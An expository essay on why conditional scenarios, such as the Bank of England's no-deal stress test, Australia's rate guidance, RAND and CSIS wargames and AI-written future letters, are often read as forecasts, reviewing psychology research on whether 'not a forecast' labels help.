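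Phil Aldrick of *The Times* asked how likely the worst case was. Carney answered that no deal with no transition was "a tail possibility", perhaps a growing one, and that stacking one worst case on another made the combination less likely still. To see how quickly the probability shrinks, suppose that a no-deal exit had a 20% chance. Suppose too that the border had a 25% chance of failing if there was no deal, and that investors had a 50% chance of panicking if both of those things happened. The chance of all three would be

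0.20 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

Carney gave no probability for the scenario. Listeners learned that the Bank considered it unlikely, but they could not tell whether that meant 1% or 15% (both figures are invented for illustration).

Readers could forget that the scenario assumed no deal, or remember that but forget that it also assumed nearly everything would then go wrong. RCP8.5 had been open to the same two mistakes.

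The second mistake mattered most to members of parliament. They were about to debate the government's deal and had some control over whether Britain left without one, so they needed to know the *expected* result of leaving without a deal. But the Bank had published only two no-deal scenarios, both built on worst-case assumptions. Quoting the 8% as the likely effect of no deal would have exaggerated the risk, even if the person quoting it understood that it applied only if there was no deal.

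The Bank had chosen the worst case to find out whether banks could survive it. It concluded that they could, and Carney said the exercise was "not supposed to make people scared". Caroline Binham of the *Financial Times*, one of the few to question that conclusion, pointed out that the Bank's regular stress test assumed a fall in output of only 4.75%, and asked how passing it could show that banks would survive a fall of 8%. Sam Woods, a deputy governor, replied that the regular test added a global downturn and misconduct costs to the British recession. The British part alone would cost banks about as much as the disorderly exit. A single headline number, such as the fall in output, can therefore be a poor guide to how severe a scenario is for the banks being tested.

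The Bank used the 8% fall as an input to a test of banks. Reporters treated it as the main result, which is not surprising, since a collapse in output affects far more people than a bank's capital ratio does. An author who builds an alarming scenario to deliver a reassuring finding can therefore expect readers to remember the alarming part.

Britain left in January 2020 with a deal and a transition period, so the condition never held and the 8% was never tested.

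### Australia's guidance on interest rates

The Reserve Bank of Australia's trouble came from conditional forward guidance, not a stress test. *Forward guidance* is what a central bank tells the public about its future interest rates. Banks use it to try to influence expectations, because lower expected rates make long-term borrowing cheaper today. The Reserve Bank used it heavily during the pandemic, when its main rate was already almost zero and it had little room to cut further.

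In March 2020 the bank's board said that it would not raise the rate until the country was making progress towards full employment and the board was confident that inflation would stay between 2% and 3%. In November it tightened the condition by requiring actual inflation, not just the forecast, to be "sustainably" in that range, which would need much faster wage growth. It also began to say when this might happen, at first expecting no rise for at least three years. In February 2021 it said that it "does not expect these conditions to be met until 2024 at the earliest".

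The board had worked out the date from its already published rule for raising rates and forecast for the economy. The date was therefore a forecast, unlike the 10% unemployment in a stress test, but many people heard it as a promise. Inflation then rose much faster than the bank had expected, and the board raised the rate by a quarter of a percentage point in May 2022 and by half a point in June. Many people accused the bank of breaking its word.

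The bank had tried to prevent this. When a journalist asked in February 2021 whether its "pledge" was too good to be true, Philip Lowe, the governor, answered, "I haven't pledged anything". The deputy governor said in May that policy depended on the state of the economy, not the calendar, but people still read the guidance as a pledge.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* concluded that people found a date easier to understand and recall than a set of conditions. By repeating "2024", the bank had created what the review called "a strong anchor point". Some commentators also focused on a number within the conditions. Lowe had suggested that wage growth would probably need to exceed 3% before inflation could stay on target, and they concluded that the bank now had a wages target.

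Memory is only part of the explanation. The bank had also given people reason to believe in the date by undertaking to hold the yield on three-year government bonds close to its main rate, buying bonds if necessary. By 2021 that meant a bond maturing in April 2024, so the bank was backing its statements about 2024 with money. It also could not easily bring the date forward without undermining the bond target. The Bank of Canada, which in the review's account had no such tie to a date, moved its own expected date from 2023 to the second half of 2022 as the outlook improved.

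The Reserve Bank also had a motive for playing down uncertainty. Its board considered describing the risks more fully but worried that this would "muddy" the message and weaken the stimulus. It did not say publicly what it would do if the economy recovered faster than expected. The phrase "2024 at the earliest" allowed for a later rise but did not address an earlier one. The bank now thinks it should have considered the possibility of a faster recovery more seriously. A warning that the date was conditional would have meant more if the board had also described a future in which rates rose in 2022.

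It is hard to say how many Australians believed the bank had made a promise. The review relies on media and market commentary, and the bank did not survey the public or test what people remembered, so the review's explanation about dates and conditions is plausible but unproved. The review cites earlier research that found a high risk of misreading when central banks mix dates with conditions.

Financial markets provide the best evidence of what people believed. In about February 2021, just as the bank was adopting 2024 as the date in its guidance, traders in interest-rate swaps (contracts whose prices reflect expected rates) began to allow for a rise before then. They had not taken the guidance as a promise, or at least did not trust it. Household borrowing is less informative. Fixed-rate loans reached nearly 45% of new housing lending, but they were unusually cheap, so people had reason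 to choose them whatever they expected.

The Australian case is relevant to AI simulations because people repeated the bank's date without the condition attached to it, even though the bank stated the two together in nearly every announcement. The case cannot show that people mistake an unlikely scenario for the expected one, because the bank did expect rates to stay low until 2024. A simulation of a closed strait also would not leave people feeling betrayed, as the bank's guidance did, because nobody supposes that the people who wrote it control shipping.

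The bank's remedy was to say less. It now prefers short-term guidance with few conditions and usually no date, and leaves people to infer the timing from its economic forecasts. This protects its reputation, but the public still needs some idea of when rates will rise and must rely on someone else's calculation for it. An answer without numbers would be even less useful to someone who commissions a simulation to learn how high unemployment might go.

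### What central banks publish now

Other central banks have also cut back on such guidance. In *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty*, a Bank for International Settlements study, Bell, Chavaz and colleagues (2026) examined the published reports and statements of 25 central banks in four years between 2006 and 2025. More than 55% gave descriptive guidance about interest rates in the 2010s, but only 20% did in 2025.

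The share of the central banks that publish scenarios rose from about a quarter before the pandemic to about 45% in 2025. Banks have mostly added scenarios alongside the older *fan chart*, which almost three-quarters of them still publish. A fan chart shows a central forecast surrounded by bands that widen into the future, and each band has a stated probability, usually based on how wrong past forecasts were.

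Bell and colleagues explain that fan charts were not enough in 2020 because the economy's path depended on whether a vaccine would arrive soon. A forecast that averaged the two possibilities would have described neither, but each could have its own scenario. Scenarios usually come without probabilities, however, so a reader learns more from a scenario than from a fan chart about what could cause an outcome, but less about how likely it is.

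Scenarios also require central banks to choose which risks to present. A bank rarely publishes more than one or two scenarios at a time, and Bell and colleagues warn that this can draw attention to the chosen risks at the expense of others that matter as much. It is also hard to decide how severe a scenario should be. A scenario close to the central forecast adds little to what people already know, but they may dismiss one far from it as too unlikely to matter.

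Many of these scenarios assume that the central bank does nothing new, a condition that is easy to overlook. In one of the study's model examples, a surge in demand adds two percentage points to inflation over two years if interest rates follow the path already expected, but only about one point if the central bank raises rates in response, as it normally would. Many central banks publish the first kind of scenario, partly because it is hard to predict their own reaction to a hypothetical event. A reader who quotes the two-point figure as a forecast overstates the likely effect by a factor of about two. The British government's AI scenarios can be misread in the same way because they leave out new government interventions.

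Bell and colleagues write that the public often treats conditional guidance as "an unconditional commitment". They cite two works for this, the Reserve Bank of Australia's own review and one from 2014, so the claim is not separate confirmation of what happened in Australia. Their new data record what central banks publish and cannot show how people understand it. They put finding "measures of successful communication" first among the tasks central banks still face.

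## Wargames: how single outcomes were taken as predictions

Players in a wargame decide what happens as they go, whereas a bank stress test follows an economic path that the central bank fixes in advance. A wargame therefore produces a story with an ending, and people who hear the ending often take it as a prediction.

### How a wargame works

The organisers describe a starting situation, including the forces on each side. Players then take the roles of commanders or political leaders, usually with Blue as the friendly side and Red as the enemy. On each turn they decide what their forces will do, and umpires work out the results using rules, tables, dice or their own judgement. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, does not count a computer simulation running alone as a wargame, because a wargame needs human players.

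A single play of a wargame shows only one of the courses of events that the rules and the players' choices allow. The Republic of Agora (2024) reposted a report on nuclear wargames about Taiwan by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Every game had the same starting point, but the games ended in five different kinds of outcome. In two games, the Chinese team opened with a nuclear burst high above the ground, which damages electronics. The American team responded in kind in one game and did not respond in the other, but in both, conventional fighting continued until the Chinese invasion failed. Someone who saw only one of these games would not know what other endings were possible, or how often each would occur.

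Luck can also decide a game. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, describes a student game there in which a small Red force hammered a larger Blue fleet. Red scored a hit only when a ten-sided die showed a one or a two, and it scored five hits in a row. The chance of that was

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 3 in 10,000.

A Blue player complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" If organisers had run the game a thousand times, the result would have stood out as an outlier, but they run most wargames only once.

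In what Rubel calls a *freely assessed* game, the umpires rely more on judgement than on fixed rules. If the sponsor wants to study a particular situation, the umpires may start from that situation and invent the battle results that would lead to it. Such a game can expose a flaw in a plan, but Rubel says it cannot show who would win.

### Whether games predict anything

Many practitioners say that wargames do not predict. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Elizabeth Bartels, then an analyst at the US research organisation RAND, advises military sponsors to use games to learn rather than to prove things, and says a wargame is the wrong method if they want a number. Too many things influence human decisions for anyone to check a game against reality the way an engineer checks a model of a tank, and there is no record of how weapons that do not exist yet perform.

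Rubel agrees that a game "can never be truly predictive", but also calls the predictive value of what people learn from it "critical". Most games concern the future, and a commander who learned nothing from one about the likely effects of different choices might as well guess. Rubel calls games "indicative", meaning that they can point to possible causes and effects. In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, games at the Naval War College repeatedly indicated that a fleet sent to relieve the Philippines would need supply bases on the islands along the way. That lesson was useful whether or not a war came, although the US Navy took years to give up on sailing there directly from Pearl Harbor.

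The two positions are closer than they sound. The lesson about the islands is a projection of what would happen if the fleet sailed. Practitioners are right that a game cannot forecast the war or its winner. But anyone who buys ships because of a game assumes that real battles would resemble it in some respects, and needs to defend that assumption.

A wargame may be most useful for the questions it raises. When Japanese officers rehearsed the attack on Midway in 1942, their umpires revived an aircraft carrier that American bombers had sunk in the game. Historians often cite this as a sign of overconfidence. Rubel defends the umpires because the sinking came from a lucky roll for a type of bombing that rarely hit ships. The planners made a worse mistake by ignoring someone who asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet, as they later did.

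### Why players come away convinced

Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, call a wargame a "story-living" experience. Unlike a novel's reader, a player has to make decisions, explain them to colleagues and face the consequences. Perla and McGrady argue that players suspend disbelief twice, first when they accept a role and again when they use it to build the story. Players know afterwards that the events were fictional, but the emotional effect lasts.

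Perla and McGrady mostly count this as a strength, because leaders who have experienced a disaster in a game are less likely to dismiss it as too improbable to prepare for. They want games to explore events based on their consequences rather than their relative probabilities. That may be good training for a crisis, but it is a poor way to set a budget, because setting a budget requires weighing each disaster against others that may be more likely.

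Perla and McGrady also give the game Dark Winter as an example of the danger. In June 2001, former senior officials played through a smallpox attack on the United States, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president. The organisers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider too high. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 if each person infects three others. Nunn told Congress that the game had convinced him that public health was now a national security issue and that the country was unprepared. The country may well have been unprepared, but the size of the catastrophe in the game followed from the organisers' assumption.

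The evidence for this account of persuasion is thin. Perla and McGrady draw on literary theory, anecdotes and some psychology, including an experiment that they admit "doesn't prove much". In one anecdote, President Clinton asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism after reading a novel about a biological attack. The White House had also run a wargame on the subject, so it is impossible to separate the game's effect from the novel's. The theory is also about players, whereas most officials learn about a wargame from a report or a headline.

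### How games mislead their sponsors

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study by the research organisation CNA and the Naval War College, lists about twenty ways professional games fail, sorted into five groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The "game" is only a discussion, or has no clear objectives |
| Politics | The organisers settle the outcome in advance, or players avoid politically awkward choices |
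| Design | Players do not know the equipment, or the scenario ignores political limits |
| Assessment | Umpires oversimplify, or bend the rules without recording it |
| Analysis | The sponsor declares that the game proved an idea, or rejects an inconvenient finding |

People come closest to reading a single play of a wargame as a forecast when they declare that the game proved an idea. Rubel saw this happen in 2000, in a large Naval War College game about fast, computer-networked command. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly and aggressively. This allowed Blue's commanders to strike first, and they won overwhelmingly. The verdict afterwards was that fast command worked very well, but Rubel thought the simulated national leadership was too unrealistic to support that conclusion.

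A bad wargame can do more harm than no wargame. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017) describe the opposite of a useful wargame as one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". They worry most about deliberate deception, but the sponsors of the 2000 game may have been sincere.

### RAND's Baltic games

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, RAND ran wargames for the US Army about a Russian invasion of Estonia and Latvia. In *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (2016), Shlapak and Johnson reported that Russian forces reached the edge of Tallinn, Riga or both within 36 to 60 hours in every game played with NATO's existing forces.

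The scenario gave NATO about a week of warning. Shlapak and Johnson counted 22 Russian combat battalions against 12 for NATO, which had no main battle tanks in the field. They assumed Poland's army would stay to defend Poland, and they left out nuclear weapons. The players they list came from RAND, the US armed forces and a NATO command, so Americans and their allies presumably played the Russians too. Both sides tended to choose the same general strategies each time, so the games were fairly alike.

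RAND then varied NATO's forces. With six or seven brigades in place at the start, at least three of them armoured, NATO appeared able to avoid losing in the first few days. This comparison was the most useful part of the work, because NATO could choose how many brigades to send. Shlapak and Johnson said they had not tried every alternative, and that these brigades could not hold the region indefinitely.

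Much of RAND's argument does not depend on the dice. The fastest armoured unit available, a US battalion with tanks stored in Germany, needed at least a week to ten days to reach the battle. A week of warning plus 60 hours is about nine and a half days, so the tanks would have arrived late or barely in time. Lighter troops could get there sooner but could not stop or outrun an armoured advance. The finding that NATO lacked armour nearby is therefore better supported than the figure of 60 hours, which depends on combat rules that RAND kept refining between plays.

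Most news reports kept the condition that Russia would have to invade, but they were less careful with other details. Global News' headline, *Baltic states would fall to a Russian invasion in 60 hours*, presented the slowest Russian advance in the games as a prediction. The article also said Russian forces would be in position to conquer all three Baltic capitals, although the simulated attack was on Estonia and Latvia, not Lithuania. *Foreign Policy*, in an excerpt on Small Wars Journal, likewise reported that NATO would be overrun in under three days. Banks (2016), in *Russian tanks could roll into Tallinn and Riga 'in 60 hours'*, wrote that the tanks could take 60 hours "at the most", although this was only the longest time in a few games and an actual advance could take longer.

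Some of this confidence came from RAND. On their first page, Shlapak and Johnson wrote that the games examined the "probable outcome" of an invasion, and they called the findings "unambiguous". Their remark that such an attack "may not be likely" comes on the last page, after the acknowledgements. RAND repeated "probable outcome" in a video summary, *Rethinking Russia's Threat to NATO* (2016). Similarly, RCP8.5's own modellers first called it business as usual.

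Latvia called the result "cause for concern", according to Banks. Zee News' *Russia could overrun two European nations in 60 hours* noted that the report came out as the US defence secretary was seeking new resources to guard eastern Europe. The games were clearly relevant to that request, though the timing does not show that they influenced it.

A spending decision also depends on the yearly chance of a Russian invasion and how much, if at all, new forces would reduce it, but the games estimated neither. Shlapak and Johnson put the yearly running cost of three new armoured brigades and their support at about $2.7 billion. Suppose these forces would halve the chance of an invasion. NATO would then spend an average of $54 billion for each invasion prevented if the chance without them is 10% a year, or $540 billion if it is 1%. Either amount might be worth paying, but Shlapak and Johnson acknowledged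 that the effect on deterrence was unclear.

### The Taiwan games and what repetition adds

CSIS varied its assumptions much more. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times under the same rules. They played the base scenario three times, with each important assumption set to the value they thought most likely. The other plays included optimistic and pessimistic cases and one in which Taiwan fought alone.

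In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost hundreds of aircraft, dozens of ships and tens of thousands of troops. CSIS did not present the invasion itself as a forecast. Its announcement, *Report Launch―The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), said that Chinese plans were unclear and an invasion was "not out of the question".

Because the games were repeated, journalists could report a range of outcomes, and some did. Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) reported outcomes ranging from a quick Chinese defeat to a Chinese victory. Its headline focused on the heavy losses, which were safer to generalise from than the winner. Months earlier, the Military Times headline *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* had presented CSIS's 22 games as one game with one winner. The Washington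 Times (2023) gave a count, describing what happened in "all but five of the war simulations".

A count like that depends on which cases the researchers chose to play, even though it looks like a probability. Suppose the defenders win 80% of games under favourable assumptions and 20% under harsh ones. If seven games out of ten use the favourable assumptions, the defenders should win about 62% overall. If seven use the harsh ones, they should win about 38%, even though their chances under each set of assumptions are the same. In the CSIS series, 21 of the 24 plays were outside the base scenario, so the overall share of victories is not an estimate of the chance of victory.

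The three base plays come closer to a forecast of how an invasion would go, but three is a very small sample. If the plays are independent, an outcome that is 50% likely in each has a one in eight chance of never appearing.

Varying the assumptions is still useful, even without an estimate of how likely the war is. If losses stay heavy whether or not Japan fights, a planner can worry less about predicting Japan's decision. If the winner changes, the planner learns that Japan's decision matters and can try to influence it.

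Repeating a wargame cannot correct an error built into every run, whether people or language models are playing. In an essay included in Weuve and colleagues' study, Rubel recalls officers complaining about the results of air battles in a large student game. Staff eventually found that the computer model rated Blue's aircraft as only 25% effective at night, a figure that predated modern night-vision equipment.

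Repeating a wargame also cannot test the assumptions its organisers make to start the war. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, RAND researcher Heath (2023) points out that the CSIS game assumed China had decided to invade and the United States had decided to intervene. Heath argues that such games can inform military choices but not political ones, such as whether a threat would deter China. Designers usually take today's world and add a crisis, which leaves in place most of the reasons the countries are at peace. Heath would base the politics on past wars between great powers, which tended to last longer and draw in more countries than people expected. That would probably make the scenarios more realistic, though no past war involved two powers quite like these.

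CSIS concluded from its invasion games that the United States needed to strengthen deterrence immediately. The games support the claim that a war would be ruinous, but they did not test what would deter China from starting one.

The think tank made a similar leap when it presented *Lights Out?*, its 2025 study of a Chinese blockade. At the event, recorded in CSIS's *Report Launch*, the speakers asked how Taiwan could react and whether the United States would intervene, and said that CSIS had run 26 games to answer these questions. The games can help with the first question, and *Lights Out?* sensibly concluded from them that a blockade would create pressures to escalate that are hard to contain. But the games cannot settle whether the United States would intervene, because that depends on a real president.

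## Why readers drop the condition, and whether a "not a forecast" label stops them

News reports about wargames do not show what their readers believed. Psychologists have studied belief directly by having people imagine or read about a possible event and then asking how likely it is. In many of these experiments, imagining or reading about the event made it seem more likely. In some it did not, and in one it made the event seem less likely.

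### Imagining an event

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked each of 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's record.

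Some of the students also had to explain the event they had imagined, but explaining it made no further difference. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely by creating causal links to it. Carroll argued for a simpler cause called *availability*, meaning that people judge an event to be more likely when they can easily bring it to mind. A simulation of a closed strait makes a closure easier to picture, so it could have the same effect on a trade official, although Carroll's students imagined the event themselves and the official only reads about it.

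Koehler's review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), offers another explanation. To imagine or explain something, people temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it fits what they know. Meanwhile they interpret evidence in its favour and neglect the alternatives, and some of the resulting confidence remains afterwards. On this account, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true makes them more confident in it. Every scenario requires this, because a reader cannot follow a story about a strait closing without supposing that it has closed. Better writing would not remove the problem and might make it worse.

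Imagining an event does not always make it seem more likely. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies* (Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues, 2026), 187 students listed their personal goals and rated how likely they were to achieve them. One group then imagined achieving each of nine goals three times, for 15 seconds each time. Their likelihood ratings did not rise compared with those of students who had searched for rotated letters on a screen. People have probably thought about their own goals many times, so another 45 seconds on each may add little. If that is the reason, a simulation should influence readers most when its subject is new to them.

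Imagination also seems too weak to explain the mistake at the budget meeting. Suppose that reading the simulation raised the official's probability of a closure from 10% to 15%. The probability of unemployment above 8% would then be

0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.1325, or about 13%.

That is higher than the correct 10.5%, but nowhere near the 60% of someone who has dropped the condition completely.

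### When a story seems likelier than its ending

A flood caused by an earthquake is still a flood, so it cannot be more likely than a flood from any cause. In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported that people's estimates often break this rule, which they called the *conjunction rule*. They asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul to judge the likelihood of events that might happen in 1983. Most of the 115 were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some people judged an outcome alone, and others judged the same kind of outcome together with a possible cause.

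| Outcome | Who judged it | Average estimate, outcome alone | Added cause | Average estimate, cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

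The forecasters' average estimate for the break in relations was more than three times as high when the question included an invasion. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The people asked about a flood alone may not have thought of earthquakes. If so, their 2.2% was too low, and the mention of an earthquake reminded the other group of a real danger. The two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was further from the truth. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, but they call relying on them to judge probabilities "highly misleading".

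The mechanism they propose is similar to dropping the condition. People find it more natural to ask how likely a diplomatic break would be *if* Russia invaded Poland than how likely both events are together. The answer to the first question is much higher, and it raises their answer to the second.

This pull seems to be partial. In a question about a health survey, many students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. On average, the students who made this mistake put the combined group at 45% of all the men surveyed. A separate group estimated what share of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and their average was 59%. If the first group had answered the second question by mistake, the two averages should have been about the same. Readers of a scenario may likewise give its condition too little weight without forgetting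 it entirely.

A causal link makes the error more common. Of 115 students, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have a history of heart attacks than to have such a history at all. When the age was that of a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. Scenarios are especially prone to this problem because they consist largely of causal links. Each step the author adds to make the story more convincing makes the whole story less probable.

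Offering money did not help much either. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of colours they picked came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was a shorter one with an extra green added at the front, so it could win only if the shorter one did. But it looked more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of those playing for money chose the longer sequence, compared with 62% of those playing hypothetically.

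Changing the question made the error much less common. In the health survey, 65% of 147 students gave the combined group the higher figure. That share fell to 31% when students first estimated the share of men over 55, and to 25% when the question was about 100 men instead of percentages. With both changes it fell to 11%. The table of a thousand futures for the strait uses the same method, since it makes readers count the futures in which the strait stays open. But these were students answering a question about heart attacks, so the figures are weak evidence of how much the table would help a minister.

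### What scenarios do to business forecasts

People who recommend scenarios often say that a best case and a worst case will make decision makers less sure of themselves. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) tested this on 68 business students in a forecasting course. Each student saw 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets, forecast the next week, and decided how many of each to make. A third saw only the figures. The others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, written mildly for one group and strongly for the other.

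The researchers had generated the demand figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students without scenarios missed it by 16.9 units on average, those with mild scenarios by 24.3, and those with strong ones by 23.4. The students with scenarios seem to have focused on whichever one matched the latest week's demand and discounted the other, so a random rise in demand looked like the start of a boom when they read it alongside an optimistic scenario.

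The scenarios also made no significant difference to the students' overconfidence. Their stated confidence implied that demand typically varied by about five or six units, when the true figure was 12.5 for some products and 25 for others. *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (Önkal, Sayım Yazal and Gonul, 2013) reports an earlier experiment in which people received past figures and a model's forecast, together with a best case, a worst case, both or neither. According to Goodwin and colleagues, those scenarios made people more confident in the ranges they gave.

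The test with 68 students put scenarios at a disadvantage because the stories had no connection to the demand figures, so a perfect forecaster would have ignored them. A scenario about a real product might contain useful information. Still, the result is direct evidence that people use scenarios in their forecasts even when the scenarios contain no information about what will happen.

Seeing two opposite scenarios can also change how people read each one. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019), people forecast product demand or a stock market index assuming that a best or worst case came true. Some had seen only that scenario, and others had also seen its opposite. Those who had seen both made more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them, although the opposite scenario should have been irrelevant to the case they were assuming. A ministry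 that adds an optimistic scenario for balance may therefore make its pessimistic one look worse. This is a different mistake from dropping the condition, because people were asked to assume the scenario and their forecasts under that assumption changed.

### Two experiments from 2026

Stories do not always make readers believe in their endings. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) gave 379 participants a problem with two possible answers and asked them after each of ten clues how probable each answer was. One group judged which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Some clues named a suspect, and these were one and a half times as likely to name the guilty one as the innocent one. The others were harmless details of the investigation that named neither.

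A participant who starts at 50% and sees two clues against the same suspect should reach about 69%, and an irrelevant detail should not change that. But many participants went back to exactly 50% after seeing one. This pattern best described 37% of those who read the theft story, compared with 22% of those who solved the same problem with coloured balls drawn from an urn.

Albertazzi and colleagues measured beliefs about who had committed a fictional theft, so their experiment bears on scenarios only by analogy. If readers treated an unlikely future in the same way, a few colourful details about queues of ships might move their estimate of the chance that a strait closes from 10% towards 50%. But 50% is a natural starting point when there are two equally plausible suspects, and estimates may not move towards it when the question is whether a strait will close.

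The other experiment used actual scenarios, written by a language model. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed 1,654 American parents two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. Some parents read a factual report. Others read the same content as letters GPT-4 wrote in the voice of a stranger or their own child in 2050.

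The letters made parents feel more for people living in 2050, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy and did not clearly change their donations to a tree-planting charity. Parents who read letters rated the better future as less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. The letters did not significantly change how likely the worse future seemed.

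This is direct evidence about scenarios, and it goes against the simple idea that a vivid future seems more probable. Perhaps the contrast between the two letters made the good outcome look too good to be true. The finding is tentative because Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis and counted only parents who had opened both scenarios. That left 659 parents in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups, so those who finished the letters may have differed from those who finished the report. Every group also read something, so the experiment cannot show whether reading about a future in any form makes it seem more likely.

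### Whether a label helps

Many people misread the climate and central-bank scenarios despite statements that they were not forecasts, and the Australian rate guidance despite its stated conditions. But these cases don't show that labels are useless, because even more people might have misread them without the labels.

To test the label directly, researchers could give two groups the same simulation, add the sentence "this is a scenario, not a forecast" to one group's copy, and ask both groups how likely the outcome is. None of the experiments described here did this. The closest is *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, a comparison published by RAND in which participants used either a "Scenario" or a "Forecast" version of a decision tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those with the scenario version more often chose strategies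 that did well across the whole range of possible futures. It seems this was largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

So people do respond to the difference between a scenario and a forecast when it is built into a tool. But their choices in the experiment have two possible explanations. They may have understood that a sound plan should survive unlikely futures, or come to think the worst cases were more likely than they were.

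The rest of the evidence comes from other kinds of label. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Green and Brock had people read stories, including one about a psychiatric patient who kills a child in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were in a story, the more closely their beliefs agreed with it. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally did not affect their absorption or their beliefs.

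That is discouraging, but a fiction label and a scenario label have different purposes. A fiction label means that these particular events never happened, though readers can still learn something true about hospitals or crime from a novel. A scenario label is meant to stop readers from concluding that the events are expected, while leaving them free to learn what would follow from the condition. Green and Brock's result suggests that readers do not automatically discount a story because of its label, but it does not show that they would ignore a label explaining how to use the story.

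Research on corrections is a closer match, because a correction tells readers what to stop believing. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation in memory* (2010), Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang gave people a news story and later retracted part of it. A specific warning that people tend to keep relying on retracted information reduced that reliance but did not end it. A general reminder that the media do not always check their facts did less. Combining the specific warning with an alternative explanation of what had happened worked best, but some influence remained. Albertazzi and colleagues also cite 2026 research by Musolff and colleagues in which false stories continued to affect people after being discredited.

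A "not a forecast" label resembles the general reminder. It warns readers that they might go wrong, but doesn't identify the likely mistake or give them something to believe instead. By analogy, a label should work better if it identifies the mistake and gives readers an expected case to put in the scenario's place. The analogy is imperfect because retracted information is false, while a scenario's projection may be sound.

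Labels that identify a text as AI-written seem to do even less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some readers that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by nearly ten points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift, although more than nine in ten of the labelled readers believed the labels. Ignoring the label can be reasonable, because an argument for a policy may be just as good whoever wrote it. An official who saw "generated by AI" on a simulated strait closure would likewise not learn from the label whether anyone expects the strait to close.

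That defence is harder to make for fabricated videos. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many who were warned that the video was fake still relied on it when judging guilt, including some who believed the warning. This was an error, because a fabricated confession is not evidence of guilt, and it shows that people can accept a label and still be influenced by the content it describes. Some of a scenario's influence, by contrast, may come from readers justifiably updating their beliefs.

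The theft experiment also included something like a label. Albertazzi and colleagues told everyone beforehand that some clues were equally likely whoever was guilty, but many participants still changed their minds after seeing them. For another group, the researchers replaced the irrelevant details with a plain message that there was no new information, and estimates almost never returned to exactly 50%. This is better evidence for cutting irrelevant detail than for adding a disclaimer, because the message replaced the detail, whereas a disclaimer sits next to a story the reader still reads.

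### The Citrini essay

In February 2026 the investment newsletter Citrini Research published an essay about an economic crisis in 2028, introducing it as "a scenario, not a prediction". In its scenario, AI rapidly displaces office workers, US unemployment passes 10%, and the stock market falls by 38%. Companies produce more than ever, but people without salaries cannot buy the output and eventually cannot pay their mortgages. The essay spread widely over a weekend, and share prices fell on Monday 23 February.

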